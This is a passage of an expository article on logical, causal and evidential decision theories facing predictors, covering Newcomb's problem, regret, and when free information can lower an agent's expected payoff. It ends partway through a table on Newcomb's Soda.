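# Regret and the value of information for logical decision theories facing predictors

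## Predictors, decision procedures and the kinds of regret

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the outcome. The usual rule is to choose the available act with the highest expected utility, meaning how good the result would be on average if the agent did it. Decision theorists mostly accept this rule but disagree about how to interpret "if the agent did it". The disagreement hardly matters in ordinary life, but it matters a great deal when the agent faces a predictor, which is a person, machine or process that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast.

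Logical decision theories (LDT) are a family of proposals for such cases. People with a computer-science background began developing them in the late 2000s. An agent that follows one chooses as if it were settling the output of its own decision procedure, the rule that turns its beliefs, aims and observations into a choice. If a predictor has modelled that procedure, the agent treats the forecast as depending on its choice. Two advocates, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), write in *Functional Decision Theory* that such agents don't "pay to avoid information" and that they "avoid making decisions they will immediately regret". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, such an agent would also never want to swap its procedure for another, at least in problems that are fair in a sense explained below.

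### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She has already left. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

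Suppose the 99% holds for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Then the average takings are:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A second calculation favors two-boxing. Box B is already full or empty, so let p be the chance that it is full. Two-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, and one-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more for any value of p. Neither calculation contains an error. They differ because the first gives box B a different chance of being full for each act, while the second uses the same chance for both.

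The two sums can conflict even if the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. With these prizes, the first sum favours one-boxing once her accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses this low threshold to argue that someone could stage a real Newcomb problem with present-day means. He also states conditions that most discussions leave tacit. The predictor must finish before the final deliberation starts, and participants must then have ample time to reconsider. Only the money from this one round should matter to them. Nothing they know about themselves, not even a headache or a first inclination, should change the odds that the forecast matches their choice.

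Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus. He favors taking both boxes against any realistic predictor. He makes an exception for a predictor that simulates the participant's thoughts, because a participant who might be the simulation has an ordinary causal reason to take one box.

### Three ways to evaluate an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn you had chosen. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, puts both in a compact notation, where A is the act, U is the utility that results and E is the expected value:

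EDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | A = a)

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(U(a))

The first expression is the average utility in the cases where the agent does a. The second is the average utility if something from outside set the act to a without changing anything that came before it. Many writers express the second as E(U | do(A = a)), using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator. This operator sets one variable in a causal model to a chosen value, recalculates whatever depends on that variable and leaves the rest alone.

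LDT has the same form, with the intervention in a different place. In a lighter notation than Yudkowsky and Soares use for their version, with D(x) for the output of the agent's decision procedure when it has observed x:

LDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | do(D(x) = a))

A CDT agent facing Newcomb's predictor treats only its physical act as variable. The forecast does not depend on that act, so the agent uses the same p for both options and takes both boxes. An LDT agent instead treats as variable the result of a computation that the predictor has also run, more or less accurately, in her model of the agent. A different result would change both the act and the forecast, so the LDT agent compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box. The EDT agent also takes one box, because one-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full.

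EDT and LDT can recommend different acts when an act is correlated with an outcome for reasons unrelated to prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and LDT agents smoke because the lesion contains no model of anybody's reasoning, and their decision procedure's output doesn't affect whether they have it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this problem is badly confused and would like philosophers to drop it, but it quickly shows that LDT is distinct from EDT.

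Under the LDT formula, an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure had a different output. A given procedure has only one output on a given input, so the agent is imagining something logically impossible, like a different answer to a sum. The formula's weakness is that nobody has a general method for working out what else would then be different. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this and assume that the agent already has a map of the relevant dependencies.

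Three logical decision theories recur in the literature. Timeless decision theory (TDT), set out in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), has the agent update on its observations and then choose as if setting the output of its own computation. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) has the agent judge each possible response to an observation using its prior, the beliefs it held before it observed anything. Functional decision theory (FDT), the 2017 version, has the agent intervene on the output of its decision function within a model of the world.

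### Acts and policies

Taking an umbrella is an act. "Take the umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it" is a policy: a complete mapping from possible observations to acts. In Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses, so the distinction makes no difference. It makes a large one in a variant by Gary Drescher, where both boxes are transparent. Here the predictor fills box B if and only if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing it full, will leave box A behind. Two possible sights and two possible acts make four policies. With a 99% accurate predictor they pay, on average:

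| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

The best policy requires the agent to leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing it beside a full box B.

Economists call a judgement *ex ante* if the agent makes it before observing anything, and *interim* if the agent makes it after an observation but before knowing the outcome. Ex ante, the policy in the top row of the table is worth far more than either policy of taking both boxes when box B is full. Once the agent sees that box B is full, taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking only box B is worth $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents use the interim values and take both. A competent predictor foresees this, so they rarely see a full box. UDT and FDT agents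 use the ex ante values, even when they can see the money.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer to state FDT in terms of policies, although for simplicity their 2017 formulas choose acts. In the act version, an agent facing the full box reasons that if its procedure had produced "take both", it would probably be looking at an empty box. Anyone who thinks the choice should be judged from the interim view will object that the agent is ignoring what it can see.

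### Three claims about regret and information

The first claim is that the agent never regrets its choice. Regret here means judging, by one's own theory, that another act would have been better. A diner feels it if she orders the fish and then, having learnt nothing except that she ordered it, thinks the steak was the better order. Such regret differs from the disappointment of someone who made a sensible bet and lost.

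Any such judgement compares what happened with something that did not happen, and the theories fill in the missing half differently. Make the predictor perfect, to keep the numbers clean:

| What happened | What CDT puts in its place | What LDT puts in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Took both boxes, got $1,000 | $0: no regret | $1,000,000: regret of $999,000 |
| Took only box B, got $1,000,000 | $1,001,000: regret of $1,000 | $1,000: no regret |

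After two-boxing and receiving $1,000, the CDT agent imagines leaving box A behind while box B stays empty. Yudkowsky and Soares have it remark, "I sure am glad I two-boxed." An LDT agent judges that the same choice lost most of a million dollars, an average of $979,000 with the 99% predictor. An EDT agent agrees with the LDT agent if box B stays closed until it chooses, but agrees with the CDT agent if it sees the contents first.

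So an agent can easily avoid regretting its choices by its own measure, since it chose by that measure. Avoiding regret is harder mainly when settling on an act teaches the agent something, because the new belief can then favour a different act. Yudkowsky and Soares concede a closely related point about the argument that two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever box B holds. They accept that every theory has its own version of "better whatever happens" and that none of these is neutral, so they prefer to count the utility that agents actually obtain. Defenders of CDT do not accept that count as neutral either, and Sjölander complains that authors keep declaring that one theory performs better without defining performance. He proposes imagining each theory imposed on a whole population and comparing the results.

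The second claim is that the agent never regrets its procedure, meaning that by its own theory it never prefers to have a different one or to be bound in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who values getting fit at $1,000,000, which takes a few dozen trips to the gym, and values each skipped session at $1,000. No single session makes the difference, so skipping tonight is right by a CDT agent's own standards, and it skips all the other sessions for the same reason. Yet in January it would have gladly paid a friend to make it go. The LDT agent treats tonight's decision and next week's as outputs of one procedure, so it goes to the gym.

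This claim can be false when the first is true. The philosopher James Joyce, a defender of CDT, imagined a two-boxer called Rachel and a one-boxer called Irene. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an unfinished web tutorial that argues for LDT, quotes their exchange at length. Rachel admits that she wishes she were Irene's type but denies that this makes her choice a mistake. She says she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice", and that by the time she chooses she can do nothing about her type. The LDT reply is that Rachel's decision procedure is settling her type as she chooses.

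In a case from Arbital, a CDT agent pays $100 before the predictor arrives for an armed assistant who will shoot the agent unless it leaves box A behind. Once the predictor has made its forecast, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant home. Yudkowsky calls an agent "reflectively inconsistent" whenever it wishes it had a different decision algorithm. A CDT theorist can accept the label without seeing it as an objection, since on this view only a commitment made before the forecast influences it.

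Not every wish of this kind counts against the agent, as Yudkowsky points out. Suppose a superintelligence threatens to kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, and it can read your thoughts to check. Any sane parent would want to become, temporarily, someone who chooses that way. He therefore restricts the test to problems in which all agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff, however they reached it. Later writers call a problem fair if its payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do in it and not on how the agent decides. Two-boxers object that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair because it rewards predicted irrationality. Yudkowsky answers that the predictor pays anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reason for taking it.

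The third claim is that the value of an observation, defined as the agent's expected utility with it minus its expected utility without it, is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved this, under certain assumptions, for an agent whom nobody is predicting. But a cashier is safer not knowing the combination of the shop's safe if a sticker by the till says she doesn't know it, because a robber then has no reason to threaten her.

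Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem. If it sees the boxes, it always takes both and averages $11,000. If it wears the blindfold, and the predictor forecasts the blindfolded choice, it faces the original Newcomb problem, takes one box and averages $990,000. Seeing the boxes therefore lowers its average payoff by $979,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold and would pay nothing for it, so an agent's unwillingness to pay for a blindfold doesn't show that it is content with its decision procedure.

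An agent that chooses its policy ex ante can choose one that ignores an observation, so observing cannot leave it worse off than not observing, provided the predictor responds only to the policy. For example, a cashier who would refuse every threat could safely learn the combination to the vault if robbers were good at predicting her. But if robbers threaten everyone who knows the combination, regardless of how that person would respond, knowing it leaves her worse off under any decision theory.

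## Free information and unavoidable regret before 2008

I. J. Good published his proof that free information never hurts in 1967, in a short note called *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Leonard Savage, whose theory of expected utility Good relied on, had proved a version in 1954. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes two unpublished manuscript pages in which Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in the 1920s.

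The theorem compares acting now with making a free observation and then choosing from the same acts. P(s) is the probability of a state s, U(a, s) is the utility of act a in that state, and e is a possible result of the observation.

1. An agent that acts now picks the act with the highest average, so acting now is worth max_a Σ_s P(s) U(a, s).
2. The probability of each state is the average of the probabilities the agent would give it after each result: P(s) = Σ_e P(e) P(s | e). Let V(a | e) = Σ_s P(s | e) U(a, s), the value of act a once the agent has seen e. Acting now is then worth max_a Σ_e P(e) V(a | e).
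3. An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result. Looking is worth Σ_e P(e) max_a V(a | e).
4. Let a* be the best act for an agent that doesn't look. It is still available after every result, so max_a V(a | e) ≥ V(a* | e) for each e. Multiply both sides by P(e) and add up over the results. The left side becomes the value of looking and the right side becomes the value of acting now.

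So the value of information is never negative, and it is positive if some possible result would make another act strictly better than a*.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the proof with a $1 bet at even odds on the racehorse Red Rum and a free tip. Suppose the tipster forecasts a win 40% of the time, and the horse wins 80% of the time after that forecast and 20% of the time otherwise. The horse's overall chance of winning is therefore 44%, so a bet without the tip would lose 12 cents on average, and the agent doesn't bet. With the tip, the agent bets only after a forecast of a win, and those bets gain 60 cents on average. Since that forecast comes 40% of the time, the tip is worth 24 cents.

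### What the proof assumes

The proof uses the same P and the same U whether or not the agent looks, so looking itself must not change the states, their probabilities or the payoffs, though what the agent sees may change its beliefs. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz 2021) adds the example of a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. If she first reads a summary that names the villain, she will choose the biography, so she reasonably declines the summary.

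The agent must also be certain that it will update from P(s) to P(s | e) and then choose the best act. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent with doubts about its own updating can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant evidence. Skyrms shows that the evidence need not take the form of a proposition. It is enough that the agent trusts the coming change of belief, meaning that its current probability for a claim, given that its later probability will be x, is x. Ulysses fails this condition before he meets the Sirens, because he expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe but doesn't regard that future conviction as evidence that they are.

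A less obvious assumption is that the possible results don't overlap. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock face without markings, whose single hand can point in any of sixty directions. A glance rules out everything except the true position and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so the agent becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is odd. Likewise, when the number is even, the agent becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd. The agent can bet on "odd" or "even", and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, the agent expects to lose 10 cents on either bet and declines both. After looking, it always buys the losing one, so it should pay up to 60 cents not to look.

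The agent can't work out the trick because it doesn't know exactly which evidence it has received. Many philosophers will say that such ignorance is impossible. Ahmed and Salow reply that a supposed platitude like "look before you leap" shouldn't depend on a disputed theory of perception.

Savage's theory also rules out a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. A single ticket, numbered 1 to 100, can decide all four gambles, with numbers above 11 paying nothing in either option of the first pair and $1 million in either option of the second. Suppose someone with these preferences is told, before she chooses, whether the number is above 11. If it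 isn't, the two pairs now offer the same choice, so in at least one of them she would now be willing to take the option she had rejected, and for that reason she would rather not be told.

Ahmed and Salow think a weaker principle survives both of their cases: a rational agent lets its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can freely do so. The principle concerns policies, and the agent never has to learn the answer.

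### A game in which the informed player loses

The theorem can fail even for an ordinary agent when other people respond to what the agent knows. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* uses an example from the economist Martin Osborne. Two states are equally likely. Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left, Middle or Right, and neither sees the other's choice. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first. Osborne's payoffs contain one free parameter, set here to 0.1.

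| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| State 1, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that neither player knows the state. If Row plays Bottom, Column gets a payoff of 2 from Left and an average of 1.5 from either Middle or Right. If Row plays Top, Column gets 0.2 from Left and an average of 0.15 from either Middle or Right. Column therefore plays Left whatever Row does, Row's best response is Bottom, and each player gets 2.

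If Column learns the state and Row knows that she has, her best choice is Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2, whatever Row does. Row sees that she will never play Left, so he plays Top and guarantees himself a payoff of 1. Column gets 0.3, which is 1.7 less than she gets without knowing the state.

If Column had learnt the state secretly, Row would still have played Bottom and she would have collected 3. She loses only because Row knows that she knows the state. Osborne remarks that a lone decision-maker can't be worse off with more information because she can always ignore it. Column would like to ignore it too, but once she knows the state, Left is the worse choice for her, and Row can work that out. She would need some way to bind herself to Left before he chose.

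Wheeler disagrees with what he calls the received view that information can hurt only in games. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld had already set out conditions for paying to avoid information in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). One is that the agent's acts change the probabilities of the states. Two others require neither an opponent nor a predictor. The agent may have a range of probabilities instead of the single number Savage requires, or its probabilities may fail to add up over infinitely many possibilities.

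Wheeler's own attitude to a ticket that pays €100 if Germany wins the football World Cup is an example of a probability range. He would pay at most €10 for the ticket and sell it for no less than €90, so his probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose the tournament and a fair coin toss are both over, and an agent with this range has seen neither result. The agent ranks options by their worst expected value across the range. It can pay €40 for a ticket that pays €100 if the coin landed heads. Buying this ticket has an expected gain of €10, so the agent buys it.

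Now a friend offers to tell it whether the results "matched", meaning heads with a German win or tails with a German defeat. If they matched, heads is exactly as probable as a German win, and if they didn't, it is exactly as probable as a German defeat. Either way, the agent's probability of heads widens from 0.5 to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, the worst case becomes a loss of €30, and it no longer buys. It should therefore pay up to €10 to stop the friend from telling it. Bradley and Steele (2016) argue in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem fails for all the plausible theories for such imprecise agents, though they stress that a lot depends on how a theory treats a sequence of decisions.

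In the infinite case, someone has picked two positive integers, and the agent thinks every integer is equally likely for each, so it must give every integer probability zero. It can choose a bet that pays $1 if the first number is larger or one that pays 80 cents if the second is larger. By symmetry, the bets are worth 50 cents and 40 cents, so it takes the $1 bet. But if it sees the first number, it becomes certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many integers are smaller than any given number and infinitely many are larger. It then switches to the 80-cent bet. Before looking, the agent therefore expects that seeing the number would lower its winnings by 10 cents.

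### EDT and the baseball bets

An EDT agent can lose from free information even when it has a single precise set of probabilities and nobody reacts to it. Arntzenius (2007) showed this in *No Regrets* with a pair of baseball bets, and Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* gives the stakes. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time, and the agent must bet on one of them.

| | Bet on the Yankees | Bet on the Red Sox |
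|---|---|---|
| The agent wins its bet | +$1 | +$2 |
| The agent loses its bet | −$2 | −$1 |
| Average if told nothing | +$0.70 | −$0.70 |

An EDT agent bets on the Yankees if it knows only the odds. Suppose a reliable source tells it before each game whether it will win its bet. If told it will win, it would rather win $2 than $1, and if told it will lose, it would rather lose $1 than $2, so it bets on the Red Sox either way. The Red Sox still win only one game in ten, so the agent loses an average of 70 cents a game. It can foresee this, so it would pay up to $1.40 a game not to be told.

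Good's proof fails here because it assumes that each message has the same probability whichever bet the agent makes. For an EDT agent, the chance of hearing "you will win" is 90% if it is going to bet on the Yankees and 10% if it is going to bet on the Red Sox.

A CDT agent does better. If it initially thinks it is equally likely to make either bet, then after either message it is still 90% confident that the Yankees will win, so it bets on them and gains 70 cents on average. This calculation is a little fragile, because an agent that hears it will lose, and then becomes sure that it will bet on the Yankees, ought to conclude that the Red Sox will win.

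Arntzenius draws a principle from such cases, Desire Reflection, which holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. The EDT bettor violates it because, before the message arrives, it prefers the Yankees but knows that it will soon prefer the Red Sox whatever it hears. A note in *No Regrets* clarifies that ordinary changes of taste don't violate the principle, even if they are foreseeable.

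The same weakness appears if someone offers the agent in Newcomb's problem a look inside the opaque box. A blindfolded agent in the transparent version is in the same situation. Schwarz uses this offer to check Good's formula. Suppose an EDT agent is convinced that it will decline to look and will take one box. The agent is then almost certain that the opaque box is full, so step 3 of the proof assigns a value of nearly $1,001,000 to looking and then taking both boxes. That value is wrong because, if the predictor is accurate, an agent that looks and takes both boxes will nearly always find the opaque box empty.

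David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that he was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, since FDT also takes one box there. The baseball bets are better evidence for Lewis's charge, because nobody in them rewards a disposition to choose a particular way.

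### Attempts to save the theorem for CDT

Skyrms argued that CDT agents keep Good's theorem. He divides the possibilities into states K that settle, before the agent acts, everything causally relevant to the outcome. With C for the possible consequences, an act A is worth:

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) Σ_C P(C | A, K) U(C, A, K)

He then needs two conditions. First, the observation must not change the utility of getting a given consequence by a given act in a given state, which is one way of saying that the information is free. Second, it must not change the chance that the act has that consequence in that state. The second condition should hold automatically if the states include everything causally relevant. The agent then learns from the observation only which state it is in, and the proof works as before.

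Patrick Maher reached a more qualified conclusion in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (1990). A symptomatic act is evidence for a state that it does not cause. Maher found that a CDT agent may refuse free information if looking at it is a symptomatic act and the agent knows it will later choose by CDT. He also found that an agent that can control its later choices never has a reason to refuse.

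One of Schwarz's counterexamples fits Maher's description exactly. An agent must choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to check for rain. If a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would look, she put $1 in the black box. If she predicted that it wouldn't, she put $2 in the white box. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it becomes confident that she predicted this and takes the black box, which is worth 50 cents by its present beliefs. So it would pay up to 50 cents not to check the weather.

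Both of Skyrms's conditions hold in this case, since the contents of the boxes determine each act's payoff and the rain changes nothing. Step 2 of the proof fails because the agent's beliefs after looking don't average out to its current beliefs. This happens because the agent learns from the fact that it looked as well as from what it sees. If it could bind itself to take the white box regardless, looking would do it no harm.

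In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that one. Someone who saw her do it gives the agent a note naming the box, and the agent thinks the note is 90% likely to be right. If it leaves the note unread, it expects to take the box she filled and get $1. If it reads the note, it will follow it and get 90 cents on average. Good's formula doesn't capture this because it calculates the value of an uninformed choice from the agent's beliefs at the moment of choosing, when each box looks worth 50 cents. Before that moment, the agent can see that its choice will probably match the forecast, whichever box it takes.

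Schwarz works out a repaired theorem for both EDT and CDT, but it requires strong assumptions. The probability of each answer must not depend on the agent's choices, and an act must be as likely to pay off when the agent knows the answer as when the answer is true and unknown. He is also dissatisfied with the usual model of learning, because someone who finds out who a novel's villain is also learns that she now knows it, and this second fact spoils the novel. He finds Skyrms's argument "hand-wavy", and the rain case suggests that the complaint is about more than rigour.

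### The Adversarial Offer

In the rain case the CDT agent only earns less, but it loses money on average in a case from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both agree that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

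She can have predicted at most one box, so the probabilities that he was predicted to take box 1 and to take box 2 add up to no more than 1. At least one of them is therefore 50% or lower. That box is worth at least $1.50 and costs $1. A CDT buyer, who treats the contents as fixed, expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. But whichever box he buys contains money only when the seller was wrong:

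0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

The buyer and the seller both know this calculation. An EDT buyer applies it to each box and buys nothing. So does an LDT buyer whose decision procedure the seller has modelled.

Now suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer for 20 cents. He could avoid any loss for free by declining both boxes on Tuesday, but a CDT buyer can't choose Tuesday's act on Monday. He expects that on Tuesday he will prefer to buy a box, and that he will lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He would also pay up to 25 cents never to hear about the boxes, since he would then buy nothing.

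This is a case of regretting one's procedure, which Newcomb's problem had already illustrated. But here nobody rewards irrationality or offers a prize that only one type of agent can win, and a buyer of any type can keep his money by saying no.

### Choices that the agent regrets either way

The buyer also regrets his choice. As soon as he settles on one box, he thinks the other is at least 75% likely to hold the $3. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had introduced this kind of problem to decision theory in 1978 with Death in Damascus, based on an old story that Somerset Maugham retold. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death follows an appointment book based on very reliable predictions of where people will be. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Whichever city he chooses, he then has good reason to think Death will be there, so he wishes he had chosen the other.

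In Skyrms's version with money, a "mean demon" puts $1,000 under box A if she predicts that the agent will take B, and $1,100 under box B if she predicts that it will take A. Suppose she is right 90% of the time.

| Box taken | Average takings | Value of the other box, by CDT, once the agent has chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $990 | $890 |
| B | $110 | $900 | $790 |

EDT and LDT agents compare $100 for box A with $110 for box B, take B and have no regrets by their own measures. A CDT agent that is about to take B finds A more attractive, and one that is about to take A finds B more attractive. If it adjusts its beliefs gradually as it deliberates, it settles when it thinks the money is about 52% likely to be under A. Each box then looks worth about $524, although the demon's record gives the agent little reason to expect anything close to that.

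One suggestion is to let the agent choose at random. Reed Richter, a critic of CDT, replied by adding a penalty for randomising, and Skyrms gives an example in which a demon boils in oil anyone who randomises. Skyrms doesn't count the oscillation against CDT. He points out that Good's theorem doesn't imply that deliberating has no downside when it might end in no decision, so a CDT agent can have good reason to stop and pick a box.

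Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) gave a version of the problem without a predictor. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, and he is fairly sure both that he isn't one and that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose pressing is worth +10 if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. If he initially thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath, then under CDT, pressing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so he presses. But if deciding to press raises that chance to 95%, pressing is then worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5. Most people think he clearly shouldn't press.

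Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, found Egan's cases compelling and proposed a new theory that departs from CDT as little as possible. Arntzenius also concluded that neither standard theory is satisfactory, although he thinks CDT, unlike EDT, respects Desire Reflection. In his replacement theory, an agent keeps revising its probabilities for its own acts until further deliberation would not change them. This doesn't help with the Adversarial Offer, because a buyer who is evenly undecided between the boxes still thinks each is worth at least 50 cents more than its price.

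Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, defends CDT against Egan and disagrees with Arntzenius about regret. He says Egan misapplied the theory by making Paul decide before Paul had used all his evidence about what pressing would cause, including his own inclination to press. With the payoffs above, Paul should keep deliberating until he puts the chance that he is a psychopath at 1 in 11, where pressing and not pressing are both worth 0. Joyce allows him to do either. Paul will regret pressing, because it will convince him that he is a psychopath, and he will regret not pressing, because it will reassure him that he isn't. In Joyce's view neither regret makes the choice irrational, because an agent should choose by its best estimate while deciding, and beliefs that the choice later produces don't count against that.

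A puzzle that Skyrms designed for another purpose gives Joyce some support. A very good predictor has put money under three shells, and the agent may take one. If the predictor expected the agent to take shell 1, she put 10 cents under it and nothing under the others. If she expected shell 2, she put $10 there and $100 under shell 3. If she expected shell 3, she put $20 there and $200 under shell 2. A CDT agent that takes shell 3 will probably get $20 and wish it had taken shell 2. It can avoid regret only by taking shell 1, which will probably get it 10 cents.

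## Timeless and updateless theories, 2008 to 2010

Joyce accepted that a rational two-boxer may wish she were the kind of person who takes one box. Yudkowsky argued in a January 2008 blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, that such a wish showed a fault in her decision theory. He held that part of being rational is never "envying someone else's mere choices".

The word "mere" limits the principle to envy of someone's choices. If a predictor rewards people who carry a particular gene, anyone without the gene can reasonably envy them. But Joyce's two-boxer Rachel envies the one-boxer Irene only for leaving the $1,000 behind. Rachel could leave it behind too, for any reason she liked, so Yudkowsky advises anyone in her position to do the act they envy.

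He adds two considerations meant to make two-boxers uneasy. If Rachel could find a convincing argument for taking one box, she would do so and get a million dollars, so she seems to have a reason to spend another hour looking for the argument. And if her daughter had a disease that kills 90% of patients, box A held a serum that works 20% of the time, and box B might hold one that works 95% of the time, Rachel would surely be tempted to take only box B. Neither point persuades someone who is sure that the contents are fixed. On that view, the extra hour could only lead Rachel to give up $1,000, and taking the serum in box A as well could only help her daughter. Yudkowsky admits that the post is not a "knockdown criticism" of CDT.

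He worked on AI that can rewrite its own code. He pointed out that if a two-boxing program considers in advance that it might meet Newcomb's predictor, it will rewrite itself to take one box, because CDT counts the rewrite as causing the predictor to fill box B. He said he had worked out a theory that needs no such rewrite, but that explaining it would take a small book.

### The problems that TDT's claim covers

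Yudkowsky made the idea more exact in his 2010 paper on TDT. He calls a problem decision-determined if the rules that fix the payoffs refer to nothing about the agent except what it decides. The rules can involve chance, and they can refer to a decision the agent hasn't made yet, as in Newcomb's problem, but not to the agent's genes, age or way of thinking. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem fails this test because, in a footnote, he has the predictor leave box B empty for anyone she expects to decide by tossing a coin.

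Past results can't show that a problem is decision-determined. In Yudkowsky's example, vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes carriers of a certain gene ill for a month and everyone else ill for a day. By coincidence, only carriers have ever tried vaccine B. The record therefore makes the outcome appear to depend only on the choice of vaccine. It also depends on the gene, so non-carriers who know this should choose vaccine B.

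He thinks CDT is the right theory for a narrower class of problems, which he calls action-determined, where the payoffs depend only on what the agent has actually done. In these problems, a CDT agent never pays to be bound in advance and has "no negative information values". The CDT agents who would pay not to look out of the window, or not to hear about the Adversarial Offer, faced predictors, so those cases don't contradict him.

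For the wider class, Yudkowsky invents an agent called Gloria. She knows exactly which payoff, or which set of chances, goes with each decision, and she makes the decision with the highest expected utility. Facing a 90% accurate predictor, she compares $900,000 for one box with $101,000 for two and takes one. The argument that she never regrets her procedure is short:

1. In a decision-determined problem, all agents who make the same decision face the same chances of each outcome.
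2. Gloria makes the decision whose chances are best by her own utility function.
3. No other procedure would therefore give her a higher expected utility, so she has no reason to want one or to pay anyone to bind her.

The argument is valid, but it rests mostly on the description of Gloria, who does best because Yudkowsky defined her that way, so it isn't a proof about TDT. He wanted a general theory that yields Gloria's choices whenever an agent fully understands a decision-determined problem, and he argues by working through examples that TDT is that theory. He describes the core of TDT in words but puts off the formal statement because he wants to add further steps. He also says he has never seen a formal framework for comparing whole decision algorithms, and that arguments about reflective consistency will stay relatively informal until someone invents one.

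He claims to have shown only that a CDT agent expecting such problems would prefer to have Gloria's procedure, not that CDT is irrational. An agent could avoid that preference by valuing CDT for its own sake above any possible reward, which would make it trivially consistent.

An EDT agent can also wish to be bound, even if nobody is predicting it. In Newcomb's Soda, half of the participants in a clinical trial drink a soda that causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other half drink one that does the same for vanilla. Everyone who gets the chocolate soda later receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

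| | Eat chocolate | Eat vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| EDT's valuation when choosing the ice cream | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| EDT's valuation of a binding promise made before the soda | $500,000 | $501,000 |

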